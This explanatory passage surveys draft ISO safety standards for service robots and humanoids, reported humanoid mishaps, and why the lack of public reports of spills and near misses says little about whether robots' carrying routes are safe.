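ISO is revising the 2014 edition. The 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has sections on instability while carrying loads and on autonomous decisions. Its sections on fluids and extreme temperatures are under the heading of emissions, which suggests they cover leaks and hot surfaces on the robot itself. The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety", so it would be more relevant to a robot carrying coffee over a person than over a laptop. In June 2026, a final draft was in the approval phase and the 2014 edition was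 still in force.

Humanoids need further rules because they can fall over when they lose power. Work on a standard began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, and ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028. The standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in June 2026. The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public and excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal and acids. It is unclear whether boiling water would count, but given this exclusion, the standard is unlikely to settle how a humanoid should carry a pot of it. A second part will cover particular applications.

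### Incidents

There is little public evidence of accidents. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in mid-2026, makers of humanoids said they knew of no one whom their robots had seriously hurt or killed. The report mentions two mishaps that spread online. One humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Neither account involves a carried object, so neither documents the kind of hazard that a collision-free route can create.

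The makers' statement is weak evidence that such routes are safe. It comes from companies that benefit if their robots are thought safe, and it covers only serious injuries from humanoids, leaving out minor burns, ruined laptops and accidents with ordinary robot arms. There have also been few humanoids that could cause accidents, and they are only beginning to enter workplaces. Rachman and colleagues report shipments of about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026.

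Near misses are even less likely to become public. When a robot carries coffee over a keyboard and nothing spills, the owner has no reason to report it and may not notice. If robots logged exposure during normal use, manufacturers could count these passes and correct the routes before a spill occurred.
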